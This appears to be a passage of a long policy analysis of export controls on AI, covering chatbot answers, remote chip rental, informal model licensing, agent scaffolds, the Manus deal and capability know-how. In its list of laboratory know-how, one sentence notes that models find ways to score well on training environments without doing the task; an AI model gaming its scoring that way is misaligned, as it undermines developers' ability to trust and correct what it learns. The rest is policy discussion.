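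A provider would struggle to argue that it only supplies a tool, and that the user's question produces the answer, when the customer types one sentence and the model writes the design. The argument works for a company that rents out a spreadsheet, because the customer brings the knowledge. Responsibility is also less clear when another company operates between the provider and the user, as Legion did when it built its own product on Anthropic's models. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

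Models learn largely from public text, and an answer that repeats a journal article is outside the EAR. The Institute gives three reasons why the publication exemption may not cover other answers. A model can combine scattered facts or go beyond them to produce something nobody has published. Under ITAR, the military rules, only certain channels count as publication, so text from an ordinary website may not qualify. And a reply to one person is not a publication, even if anyone can open an account and ask.

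The novelty of the answer matters most under the EAR. If everything in a reply is already public, it makes no difference that the reply is private. The difficult cases are answers that arrange published facts into instructions that did not exist before. Enemark made a similar point about scientific papers, but a scientist can publish such a paper and so remove it from the EAR's scope. A chatbot user gets the instructions privately, and perhaps neither the user nor the provider will ever publish them.

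Even a conscientious provider would struggle to apply these rules to each answer. Experts can take hours to classify a piece of technical information, and whether it needs a licence depends on who receives it. A provider may need no licence to send a Canadian in Canada an answer that it could not lawfully send to a Russian in Russia. Users can also misstate their location and citizenship. A provider could avoid the problem by refusing every question about aerospace, chips or advanced manufacturing, but this would make the model useless to many engineers and students, who could turn to a Chinese model instead.

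The Institute wants agencies to concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and not demand perfect compliance. That seems sensible, because a developer can train a model and its filters to refuse help with missile guidance more reliably than to recognise thousands of technical thresholds. For AI companies, where foreign staff may use unreleased models with fewer safeguards, the Institute recommends technology control plans with detailed logs. Employers know their employees' nationalities and can choose who has access, so the ordinary deemed export rules are easier to apply inside a company than to a public chatbot.

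### Renting chips in another country

BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent time on them in, for example, a Malaysian data centre, train a model there and bring home the weights.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export jurisdiction to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. It had not become law when Commerce sent its letter in June, and the Senate does not appear to have passed it since. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not cover such use. The bill is reasonable evidence of how lawmakers understood the law in 2026, but a court would care more about what Congress wrote in 2018. The bill would be easier to apply to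 chips than to general-purpose models, because chips are on the control list and those models are not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted on chips without the bill. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around shipment restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

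The power becomes significant above a combined total processing performance of 12,000,000. An Nvidia H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold is equal to about 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758

If those chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would need roughly four months to match the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train the base model for DeepSeek's R1, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power below the threshold to train a respectable model, but would struggle to train one on the scale of the leading American models.

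The rule counts linked data centres together if they share work and data as a single system. Morrison Foerster explains that it also applies when the owner of chips already abroad switches them to serving Chinese customers, even if the owner played no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. In the same rule, BIS added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excluded American-owned buyers that meet certain conditions.

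The November rule is an end-use control on chips, so BIS did not have to declare that using a computer remotely counts as exporting it. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position but does not overturn it. The rule is also more practical than the June order. It depends on where a corporate customer has its headquarters, and a customer renting hundreds of expensive chips has a contract, a bank account and usually a known owner. Under the June order, Anthropic had to determine the nationality of anyone who opened an app. But the November rule can still fail if a Chinese company rents through a front company, or divides its work among unrelated data centres and finds a way to train across them.

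### Licensing by request

The June executive order said it authorised no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew that if they did not use the voluntary process, BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

OpenAI had already changed its plans. On 26 June, the day Commerce relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction bad news. In early July the administration reportedly approved a wider launch. Later that month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing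 two people familiar with the matter, that officials had begun choosing which organisations got early access. A White House official denied that the White House approved releases.

The administration completed the voluntary framework at the start of August but did not publish it. Ramkumar reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2026) that it covered closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempted American open-weight models. As with the old entry for weights, a developer could avoid the process by publishing its model's weights. Executives told the newspaper that skipping the review of a closed model would be risky, especially if somebody later found a safety problem.

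Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to secret standards and unchecked discretion. These would let officials favour a political ally or a company in which the president's family had invested, though Conner does not say that either has happened.

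"Licensing" fairly describes the effect of the voluntary review, but a company that skips it breaks no law, and BIS would have to find a valid legal power before it could stop the release. However, a developer that delays a model at an official's request has no decision to challenge, whereas an ordinary licence applicant can read the rules, apply and receive a decision. The Atlantic Council proposes that officials should have to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before suspending a public model, and tell Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence.

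The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for Lawfare, listed unknowns including which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer to the last question will affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and then lost access along with everyone else.

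## Agent scaffolds

Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, is one of many companies that build products on another developer's model. A product that runs the model repeatedly to complete a task contains an agent scaffold. No entry on the American control list names scaffolds. The case for adding such an entry depends on how much a scaffold adds to a model's abilities and how easily others could write one.

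### One task, step by step

A typical scaffold contains written instructions for the model (prompts), connections to tools, a record of the work so far and a way of planning. Some also divide the work among several runs of the model. ProgramBench, a test for coding agents, shows what these parts do. It gives the agent a working compiled program and requires new source code that behaves the same way. One of the programs is jq, which programmers use to search and rearrange data files. With a full-featured scaffold, the work goes roughly like this:

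1. The scaffold sends the model the task, the prompts and a list of tools for reading files, writing files and running commands.
2. The model's reply calls for a trial of jq on a small data file. The weights cannot run a program, so the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the record.
3. The scaffold sends the record back, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It can include a to-do list, which keeps the plan in view over hundreds of steps.
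4. After enough trials, the model writes source code. The scaffold saves and compiles it, then returns any error messages for the model to fix.
5. The scaffold starts a separate run of the model, called a subagent, with an empty record and instructions to compare the new program with the original. The subagent returns a short report.
6. The work ends when the model submits its program or reaches a limit on steps.

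The model writes all the code, but the scaffold determines what it has seen and tested before it starts. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, with NanoHarness, a fuller one they had built on top of it. With the simple scaffold, the agent tried the original jq 133 times, and its own version passed 25 percent of 6,491 tests. With NanoHarness, it needed only 43 trials and passed 68 percent. On a calendar program, the agent ran too few trials with the simple scaffold instead of too many. It started writing after three and passed 62 percent of the tests, compared with 75 percent after 45 trials under NanoHarness.

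### How much scaffolds add

The researchers picked those two programs as illustrations, and the average gain was smaller. These are the average scores on all 200 programs in ProgramBench, for two strong Chinese models:

| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| NanoHarness | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| OpenCode (open source) | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 52.3 | 52.8 |

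Adding subagents designed for this kind of task raised the two models' scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points, and better file tools raised them by 4.6 and 3.5. But shortening the record to save space lowered them by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed details that the models needed later.

As models improve, the benefit of a scaffold with more features shrinks on some tasks and grows on others. Hu and colleagues also ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models on 300 software bugs from the SWE-bench Pro test. OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by about 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model but by only 2.7 with the strongest. With the strongest DeepSeek model the two scaffolds nearly tied, at 34.3 and 33.7 percent. On a sample of ProgramBench tasks the pattern reversed, and only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. Fixing bugs follows a fairly standard routine that developers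 may have trained their models on, so strong models need less help with it. Rebuilding a whole program, as ProgramBench requires, takes more organisation, and the weaker models could not make good use of the extra features.

Earlier results on bug fixing also show the gap between scaffolds narrowing. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored from 33.6 to 53.6 percent depending on the scaffold. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2 to 77.6 percent, and part of that difference is due to combining two models.

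But the wrong scaffold can still lower a model's score a lot. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent with a scaffold made for software engineering and 34 percent with a general one. The gap was also large on *SpatialBench* (2025), a specialist test of analysing data on where genes are active in tissue. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4 percent with a basic scaffold, 48.1 percent with Claude Code and 61.7 percent with one made by the biology software company Latch.

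The best evidence that scaffolds matter little comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tested three recent models on 642 coding tasks. The choice of scaffold accounted for 0.3 percent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the choice of model for 2.7 percent, and the task itself for 32 percent. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3, one of the three models, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

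These findings are compatible because the tests measure different kinds of work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds ranked the same models, with a score near 1 meaning close agreement. The score was 0.85 on the CORE-Bench Hard test but only 0.15 on a test of web browsing, although the second figure is very uncertain. A regulator could not assume that a scaffold adds a fixed amount of ability to every model.

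### How the EAR classify a scaffold

A scaffold's code is software under the EAR, and its source code may also count as technology. The prompts are harder to classify because they are instructions written in ordinary language for a model to process, not code that a computer can execute in the usual sense. They look more like technology, as do unpublished design documents that explain how to build the scaffold. Because no control list entry mentions scaffolds, the distinction between software and technology rarely affects whether a company needs a licence. Most private scaffolds are probably EAR99.

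The answer changes if a developer builds the scaffold for a purpose that the control list does name, or publishes it:

| Scaffold | Probable status |
|---|---|
| A bank's private agent for writing ordinary software | EAR99 |
| A private agent specially designed for developing advanced AI chips | Listed software, 3D001 |
| A private agent specially designed to create and deliver programs that break into computers | Listed software, 4D004 |
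| OpenCode's public source code | Outside the EAR, because it is published |

The deemed export rule's distinction between source code and object code matters mainly for the two listed examples.

Whether export controls cover an agent scaffold depends heavily on the phrase "specially designed", which fits general-purpose code badly. BIS's definition covers software if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the functions described in a control-list entry. The definition excludes software developed for general purposes or for use with both controlled and uncontrolled items, but the developer has to prove that purpose with documents from the time of development.

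Suppose a company writes a loop for general programming in January. In March, another team adds prompts about finding security flaws and tools for testing attacks and sending them to a target. The complete package may be specially designed for intrusion, even though the January loop, which handles most of the steps in running the model, has not changed. The company could probably still export the loop alone without a licence, and a competent buyer could write new prompts for it. If the January records had described hacking as the goal, however, the same loop might be controlled from the start, so two identical programs could be classified differently because of their developers' records.

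### Passing requests to a controlled model

An EAR99 scaffold can still create a compliance problem if it uses a controlled model. When the June order took effect, Greenberg Traurig warned that foreign employees' requests could reach Fable 5 through internal tools and autonomous agents as well as through direct logins to Anthropic's own service.

For example, an American manager in Ohio might set up an agent that reads bug reports and sends each one to Fable 5 for a suggested fix. A German colleague on a temporary visa files a report and receives the suggestion. If using a model counts as an export, which lawyers dispute, the company may have made a deemed export to Germany, even though the scaffold has not left the country and the colleague has never opened an Anthropic account.

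A scaffold can also switch models automatically, perhaps because the usual one is busy or a newer version has appeared. The law firm advised companies to trace these indirect routes, block or redirect them, and keep records of what they did. The scaffold is a practical place to do this because it can send some employees' requests to another model.

### The intrusion software precedent

The closest precedent for a control on scaffolds concerns hacking tools. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software" to its dual-use list because governments were worried about companies selling spying systems to repressive states. Intrusion software is, roughly, software that evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections to take or change data, or to make the computer run outside instructions.

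The new entries covered the equipment and software used to generate, operate and deliver intrusion software, the technology for those tools, and the technology for developing intrusion software. They did not cover intrusion software itself. If they had, a victim who took an infected phone abroad would have been carrying a controlled item. A police force that bought a spying system, for example, would get a control panel, a program for preparing an infection and a way to send it to a phone. The control applied to that system but not to the infection on the phone.

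An agent scaffold similarly directs another program, the model, which does much of the task. The 2013 control therefore shows that governments can regulate the surrounding tools separately from the programs they direct. But a commercial spying system has a fairly clear purpose, whereas people can use the same scaffold to repair a website or attack it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed an American version in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. According to its *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters objected that the entries were too broad and described the intended items inaccurately, and that licensing would burden legitimate business. Many also warned that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could "cripple legitimate cybersecurity research".

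If a researcher in Texas discovers a flaw in a German company's program and writes an attack to prove it, explaining the attack to the company or to an Indian colleague at the next desk could require a licence, because the explanation is technology for developing intrusion software. Criminals might already be using the flaw while the researcher waits for the licence. Google said the proposal could force it to request thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences.

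A control on know-how for building powerful scaffolds would cause similar problems. Outside evaluators write scaffolds to find out what a new model can do. If a model finds a flaw in foreign software, the evaluators may need to show the whole setup to the manufacturer so that the manufacturer can reproduce the result.

The United States dropped the proposal and went back to its Wassenaar partners, who agreed on three changes in December 2017. They narrowed the wording on tools to focus on "command and control". They exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to people who can fix it) or for responding to a cyber incident. They also exempted software that only provides basic updates.

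Disclosure and incident response are fairly easy to recognise, because each involves a particular flaw or attack and somebody who needs to deal with it. An exemption for safety research on scaffolds would be harder to define, because a better scaffold that helps an evaluator discover a model's full abilities also helps a customer use them.

BIS adopted the controls in October 2021, eight years after the Wassenaar decision. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items* lists the main entries as 4A005 for equipment, 4D004 for software and parts of 4E001 for technology. The rule includes a licence exception that lets companies send these items to most countries without an individual licence. The exception does not cover a few heavily sanctioned countries or many government customers elsewhere. It also excludes most private customers in countries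 such as China and Russia, unless the export is for purposes such as vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Exporters cannot use it if they have reason to know that the recipient will break into a system without the owner's permission.

For scaffolds, this focus on the customer and purpose is more useful than a technical definition. Claude Code first appeared in February 2025, so it was less than two years old in late 2026. A definition that takes eight years to negotiate would probably describe products no longer in use. The 2021 rule also left published tools outside the EAR, so anyone can still share an open-source hacking scaffold worldwide.

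### The exposure of Claude Code

Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, one of the most widely used scaffolds. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed on 31 March 2026 that version 2.1.88 included a source map. A source map is a debugging file that connects the compressed code users run to the readable code programmers wrote. Within hours, people had copied the code to several public sites.

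The leak exposed about 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files, according to a Fortune report by Nolan (2026). Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak was not a security breach. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that it was the second such leak in just over a year and revealed unreleased features and internal data on model performance. The files did not contain the weights of Anthropic's models.

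Claude Code was probably EAR99, so Anthropic would not have needed a licence to send the source code to most countries. If it had been a listed item, lawyers could have argued over whether an accidental release counts as publication. Anthropic kept its copyright, which limits what competitors may lawfully do with the code, but it could not use copyright or export law to retrieve every copy.

The leak may have helped competitors less than its size suggests. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the open-source OpenCode scored within a percentage point of Claude Code on ProgramBench with both models. But the results came out six months after the leak, so OpenCode's developers had time to learn from it. A small difference on one benchmark also does not measure the commercial value of the unreleased features.

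### Manus and China's export catalogue

China has gone further than the United States in treating agents as strategic technology. In March 2025, a Chinese start-up launched Manus, an agent that relied heavily on other companies' models, including Anthropic's. The start-up's own contribution was largely the scaffold. It moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and Meta bought it for about $2 billion in December.

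In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check the sale of Manus to Meta against the laws on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that officials were examining whether moving Manus's staff and technology to Singapore had required an export licence.

In the end, China blocked the purchase under a different law. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued a one-sentence order telling the companies to undo the deal, without giving reasons. The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) concludes that the order rested mainly on foreign-investment review rules, because the office responsible for those reviews issued it. Unlike technology-export law, those rules allow officials to reverse a completed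 purchase. By September, Manus was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

The export catalogue probably did not cover Manus's main technology at the time. TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) described "core AI algorithms" as restricted. But the July 2025 catalogue, as translated by CSET (2025), has much narrower software entries, including Chinese speech recognition, exam marking and personalised recommendations, and none of them mentions agents.

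On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue, including some for agents. The draft exempts technology already published in open-source releases or academic papers. Until the final version takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign party take control of its owner. The Manus sale fits the last case. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal excludes access through hosted services, so customers abroad can still use Chinese models that way.

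Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese magazine, describes the proposed thresholds. Meeting any one of these would make an agent technology restricted:

- **Planning:** the agent can divide a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks with 80 percent accuracy, and complete 90 percent of them.
- **Coordination:** at least 60 agents can work together at once, take no more than twice as long as a single agent and reach 85 percent consistency.
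- **Tool use:** the agent supports at least 200 outside tools, chooses correctly 90 percent of the time and succeeds 90 percent of the time when it combines several.

These thresholds are usefully specific, but several measure the scaffold and the model together. If a developer installs a stronger model, the success rate on subtasks might rise from 85 to 92 percent, and the unchanged scaffold could become restricted. The result also depends on which tasks the tester chooses. Supporting 200 tools is not a major technical achievement now that many tools use a common format for connecting to models.

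### Cheap gains that are easy to copy

The best reason to control scaffolds is that they can make a model more capable without the cost of training a new one. NanoHarness raised two models' ProgramBench scores by 6 to 7 points without changing their weights. The specialised biology scaffold added 23 points over the basic one. Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads an open-weight model, could do considerably more with it by adding a good scaffold.

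A university-led team built NanoHarness on top of public code and recovered about four fifths of the improvement that Claude Code provided. Some useful discoveries are even easier to pass on because they fit in a single sentence. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists one case in which reducing an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80 to 100 percent. AI models can also now write much of the code for a new scaffold.

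The gains also depend on having a capable model. The weaker models in Hu and colleagues' ProgramBench tests gained little from OpenCode. A group with a strong model can probably write a decent scaffold itself. A general licence requirement would therefore burden many software companies and do little to slow a competent rival.

A narrower control could be worthwhile for private scaffolds built for dangerous work, especially if they contain expert procedures and tested tools that outsiders would struggle to reproduce. The entry for intrusion tools already covers scaffolds built for intrusion. BIS can use its end-use controls for others, such as an agent built to help a weapons laboratory grow a dangerous virus, without having to define "scaffold".

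## Capability research

Capability research leads to better models, while scaffolds help people get more from an existing model. The research produces mostly know-how, which has no entry on the American control list. Writing one would be difficult because this know-how takes many forms and much of it is already public.

### What an AI laboratory knows

Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published measurements of how language models improve as developers add weights, data and computation. Anyone can read both papers, but a laboratory that wants to train a leading model also needs knowledge that its competitors keep to themselves:

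- **Unpublished methods** are changes to the architecture or training that produce a better model from the same computation.
- **Data recipes** specify what to collect, how to filter it and how much of each kind to use.
- **Training environments** are simulated tasks, such as repairing a program, in which a model practises and software scores the result. They are hard to build because models find ways to score well without doing the task.
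- **Failed experiments** tell researchers which promising ideas to avoid.
- **Operating skill** keeps thousands of chips working together for months.

Failed experiments can cost more than the successful training run. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to the final training of the models it released. When DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million, it said the figure left out earlier research and trial runs.

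Meta's Llama 3 report shows why operating skill matters. During 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, the team had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, yet kept the chips doing useful work more than 90 percent of the time. Engineers can write down some of this skill, as Meta did when it published the logbook of an earlier large run in 2022, but recognising a fault quickly takes practice.

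In 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to match a DeepSeek result in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours the ones that score well. Their first attempt, using DeepSeek's published method, scored 30 points on a mathematics competition test, against DeepSeek's 47. They reached 50 after making four changes, all of which they published in a paper called DAPO. The details missing from DeepSeek's published method made a large difference, but a capable team found its own substitutes within about two months.

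### What the law covers now

No entry on the control list covers the know-how for training general-purpose models. Under the official text reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, a training recipe is controlled only if the kind of model it produces is on the list. Even the former entry for model weights did not cover the methods for producing them.

The 2020 entry for satellite imagery software came closest to controlling training methods, because it listed a program for training neural networks. Bown (2020) notes that American companies had never needed a special licence to sell such software abroad before. But the entry covered only one application, not training methods in general.

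An unpublished recipe still counts as technology subject to the EAR, because developers need the information to make a model, but it is probably EAR99. A laboratory in San Francisco could teach it to a Chinese engineer on a temporary visa, or email it to an ordinary commercial company in Shanghai, without a licence. The laboratory would need a licence to share it with most recipients on the Entity List or for military intelligence uses, and BIS's May 2025 warning about helping certain foreign projects would also apply.

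Trade secret law does more to keep these recipes in the country. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years. But the law protects only what the owner tries to keep secret, so a company can sell its own recipe abroad without breaking trade secret law. The law also does not stop researchers from using their general skill in a new job. California, where most leading American laboratories are, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

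### Drafting a control

BIS could close this gap with an entry modelled on the one for chip know-how. The entry might control unpublished technology "required" for the development or production of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. It would cover only know-how peculiarly responsible for reaching that level, like processes D and E in BIS's example of product X.

The controlled level is an amount of computation, so the entry would cover know-how for using that much of it, such as ways to keep 30,000 chips running together. It would not cover the know-how that a rival with few chips wants most, such as a method that trains an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, because that helps a developer stay below the controlled level.

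BIS could instead set the threshold at a score on difficult tests. The table applies both versions to five kinds of know-how:

| Item | Required to exceed 10²⁶ operations? | Required to exceed a set score? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention kernel | Probably not | Probably not |
| Learning-rate schedule | Perhaps, for settings specific to very large runs | Perhaps, for the same settings |
| Data mixture | No | Yes, if it makes the difference |
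| Reinforcement-learning recipe | Usually not | Probably |
| List of failed experiments | No | No |

An attention kernel is a small program that runs on a chip and computes attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others. FlashAttention-3, a kernel published in 2024, uses up to 75 percent of an H100's peak speed, compared with 35 percent for its predecessor. If attention takes a fifth of the time in a 90-day training run, a kernel twice as fast shortens the run to 81 days. That could save millions of dollars, but the developer could have trained the same model without the faster kernel. Developers of small models use the same kernels, so a kernel resembles BIS's processes A, B and C, which do not count as "required".

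The learning rate sets how much each step of training changes the weights. A common schedule raises it quickly to a peak and then lowers it along a cosine curve:

η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

Here η(t) is the learning rate at step t, T is the number of steps in the decline, and η_max and η_min are the highest and lowest rates. The formula is in textbooks, but the best values depend on the model. Too high a peak can ruin an expensive run, so developers test small models and extrapolate. Meta published a peak of 8 × 10⁻⁵ for its largest Llama 3.1 model. An unpublished value that makes a very large run possible might count as "required", but an employee could memorise it in seconds. It would also be of little use to someone training a different architecture.

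The count of operations depends on the number of weights and the amount of data, so changing the data mixture does not affect it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 rule also excluded data collection and curation from the count. Meta reported that Llama 3's mixture was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text, but a reader learns little from these percentages without the filters and the documents.

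With a threshold based on test scores, a data mixture could count as "required", depending on which model officials used as the starting point. Suppose the threshold is 70 points, a basic model scores 66, and a better mixture and a better training recipe each add three points. If the company already uses the recipe, its model scores 69 and only the mixture is "required" to pass 70, but if it already uses the mixture, only the recipe is "required". BIS's example avoids this problem by assuming that everyone agrees on which processes came first.

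A control based on a model's score could cover a reinforcement-learning recipe. The DAPO changes, for example, raised a model's score from 30 to 50, so they would be "required" for a threshold of 45. A control based on computation, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, would not cover them because the model's main training took only about 3.5 × 10²⁴.

A list of failed experiments falls outside both versions, because a method that did not work is not responsible for achieving anything. The list can still be very valuable. If a laboratory tests 20 ideas at $1 million each and two succeed, a rival with the list of 18 failures can get the same result for $2 million instead of $20 million. An entry broad enough to cover that list would have to control any information that makes research cheaper, including much of what researchers tell one another in ordinary conversation.

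A better target would be the complete package of code, data, settings, training environments and instructions for repeating a particular run. This resembles the "build-to-print" technology already defined in the EAR. Officials could recognise such a package fairly easily, and few employees need all of it. But a departing researcher could still take the best ideas in their head. The laboratory would also need licences for foreign staff unless BIS exempted employees, as it did for weights.

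### Control the chips or guard the secrets

One response to these difficulties is not to control the know-how. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), accepted that democratic countries would face serious risks if they lost their lead in AI, but thought controls on general-purpose AI software were unlikely to work. Flynn recommended concentrating on hardware, above all the equipment for making advanced chips. CSET also warned in its summary of the brief that some restrictions could help China replace imports and weaken the supply-chain advantage of the United States and its allies.

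American policy has mostly followed this advice, and controls on chips and chipmaking equipment have grown since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule lists "algorithmic theft" among the threats that advanced AI could support, but it restricts computing power, not algorithms. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shopper. Officials can apply this exemption by asking what a customer does with rented chips, whereas an algorithm for training recommenders may work just as well for something else.

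Flynn's warning about import substitution is harder to assess. Chinese companies have designed more of their own AI chips since 2022, but China was already spending heavily on its chip industry.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued instead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that research secrets needed protection immediately, while model weights would matter most once artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the work of a human expert across most fields) existed. He said laboratories were already developing the methods for building it and guarding them badly. He wanted laboratories to vet staff thoroughly, isolate their most sensitive work and eventually accept government help against foreign spies.

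Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms were worth about half an order of magnitude of computing power a year. At that rate, two years of secrets are worth as much as ten times as many chips. Epoch AI found a slower rate, with the computation needed for a given level of performance halving every eight months. Even at that rate, a one-year lead is worth 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times the computing power, so a rival with a little over a third of the chips could make up the difference by stealing a year's worth of methods.

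Chip controls and secrecy therefore support each other, and a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to steal methods. But most of what Aschenbrenner wanted is security rather than export licensing, which would not stop a spy. Strict limits on who can see what also slow down honest researchers who need to compare results. His estimate assumes that rivals would not soon discover the same methods on their own, but the DAPO team quickly found replacements for the details DeepSeek left out.

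### Stop the research or keep it open

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California wants to stop capability research in every country. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in the institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction if developers build it too early. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above a set amount of computation and track AI chips to check compliance. It would also ban research that "advances toward artificial superintelligence or endangers the agreement's verifiability".

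The main limit in the draft is 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what the base model for DeepSeek's R1 used. A fixed limit on computation would weaken if research continued. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months, it would fall about 180-fold in five years, and a run of 10²⁴ operations could then match one of about 1.8 × 10²⁶ today. A lasting ban on large training runs therefore needs some restriction on research, or a limit that keeps falling.

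Enforcing a research ban would be much harder than counting chips. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and inspectors can visit it, but two people can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard. They would eventually need chips to test it at scale, which gives inspectors some chance of finding them. Scher and colleagues propose several kinds of verification because they do not expect the parties to trust each other, and acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Their aim differs from that of export law, which lets a country's own laboratories continue and normally leaves published results alone. Under the treaty, publishing a forbidden result would be one of the most serious breaches.

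Supporters of open science, in the tradition of Directive 189, hold that a country gains more from exchanging unclassified research than it loses by letting foreigners read it. Many important AI methods came from people building on rivals' papers, and outside scientists can check a company's claims only if they know what it did.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives this tradition of openness only partial support. Bostrom expected openness to bring mostly benefits in the short and medium term, because more people could use and improve the technology. Nearer to very advanced AI, he thought openness could tighten the race, leaving the leader less able to slow down and make a system safe. But he also thought secrecy could let one group gain too much power. He favoured sharing safety techniques more than sharing everything that advances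 capability.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, the doctoral thesis of AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane, studies attempts to govern the sharing of trained models and other software that scientists release along with their papers. Researchers had treated free release as a normal part of science, but some began to try alternatives. OpenAI released GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in stages from smaller to larger versions, and offered its successor, GPT-3, through a hosted service. In both cases it published papers about the methods while limiting access to the weights.

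*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) recommends "controlled, arm's length interactions" with AI systems through cloud services, with barriers against modification and reverse engineering. This would restrict the finished tool while keeping much of the science open, the reverse of the Bucy panel's priorities. The approach makes sense when using a model takes far less skill and money than rebuilding it from a paper. But two graduate students at Brown University reproduced the largest GPT-2 model in August 2019 with about $50,000 of computing credits, three months before OpenAI released it. Reproducing a leading model today would cost vastly more, so withholding the weights should delay others for longer, unless the published methods also make training much cheaper.

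### Nuclear knowledge that is secret from birth

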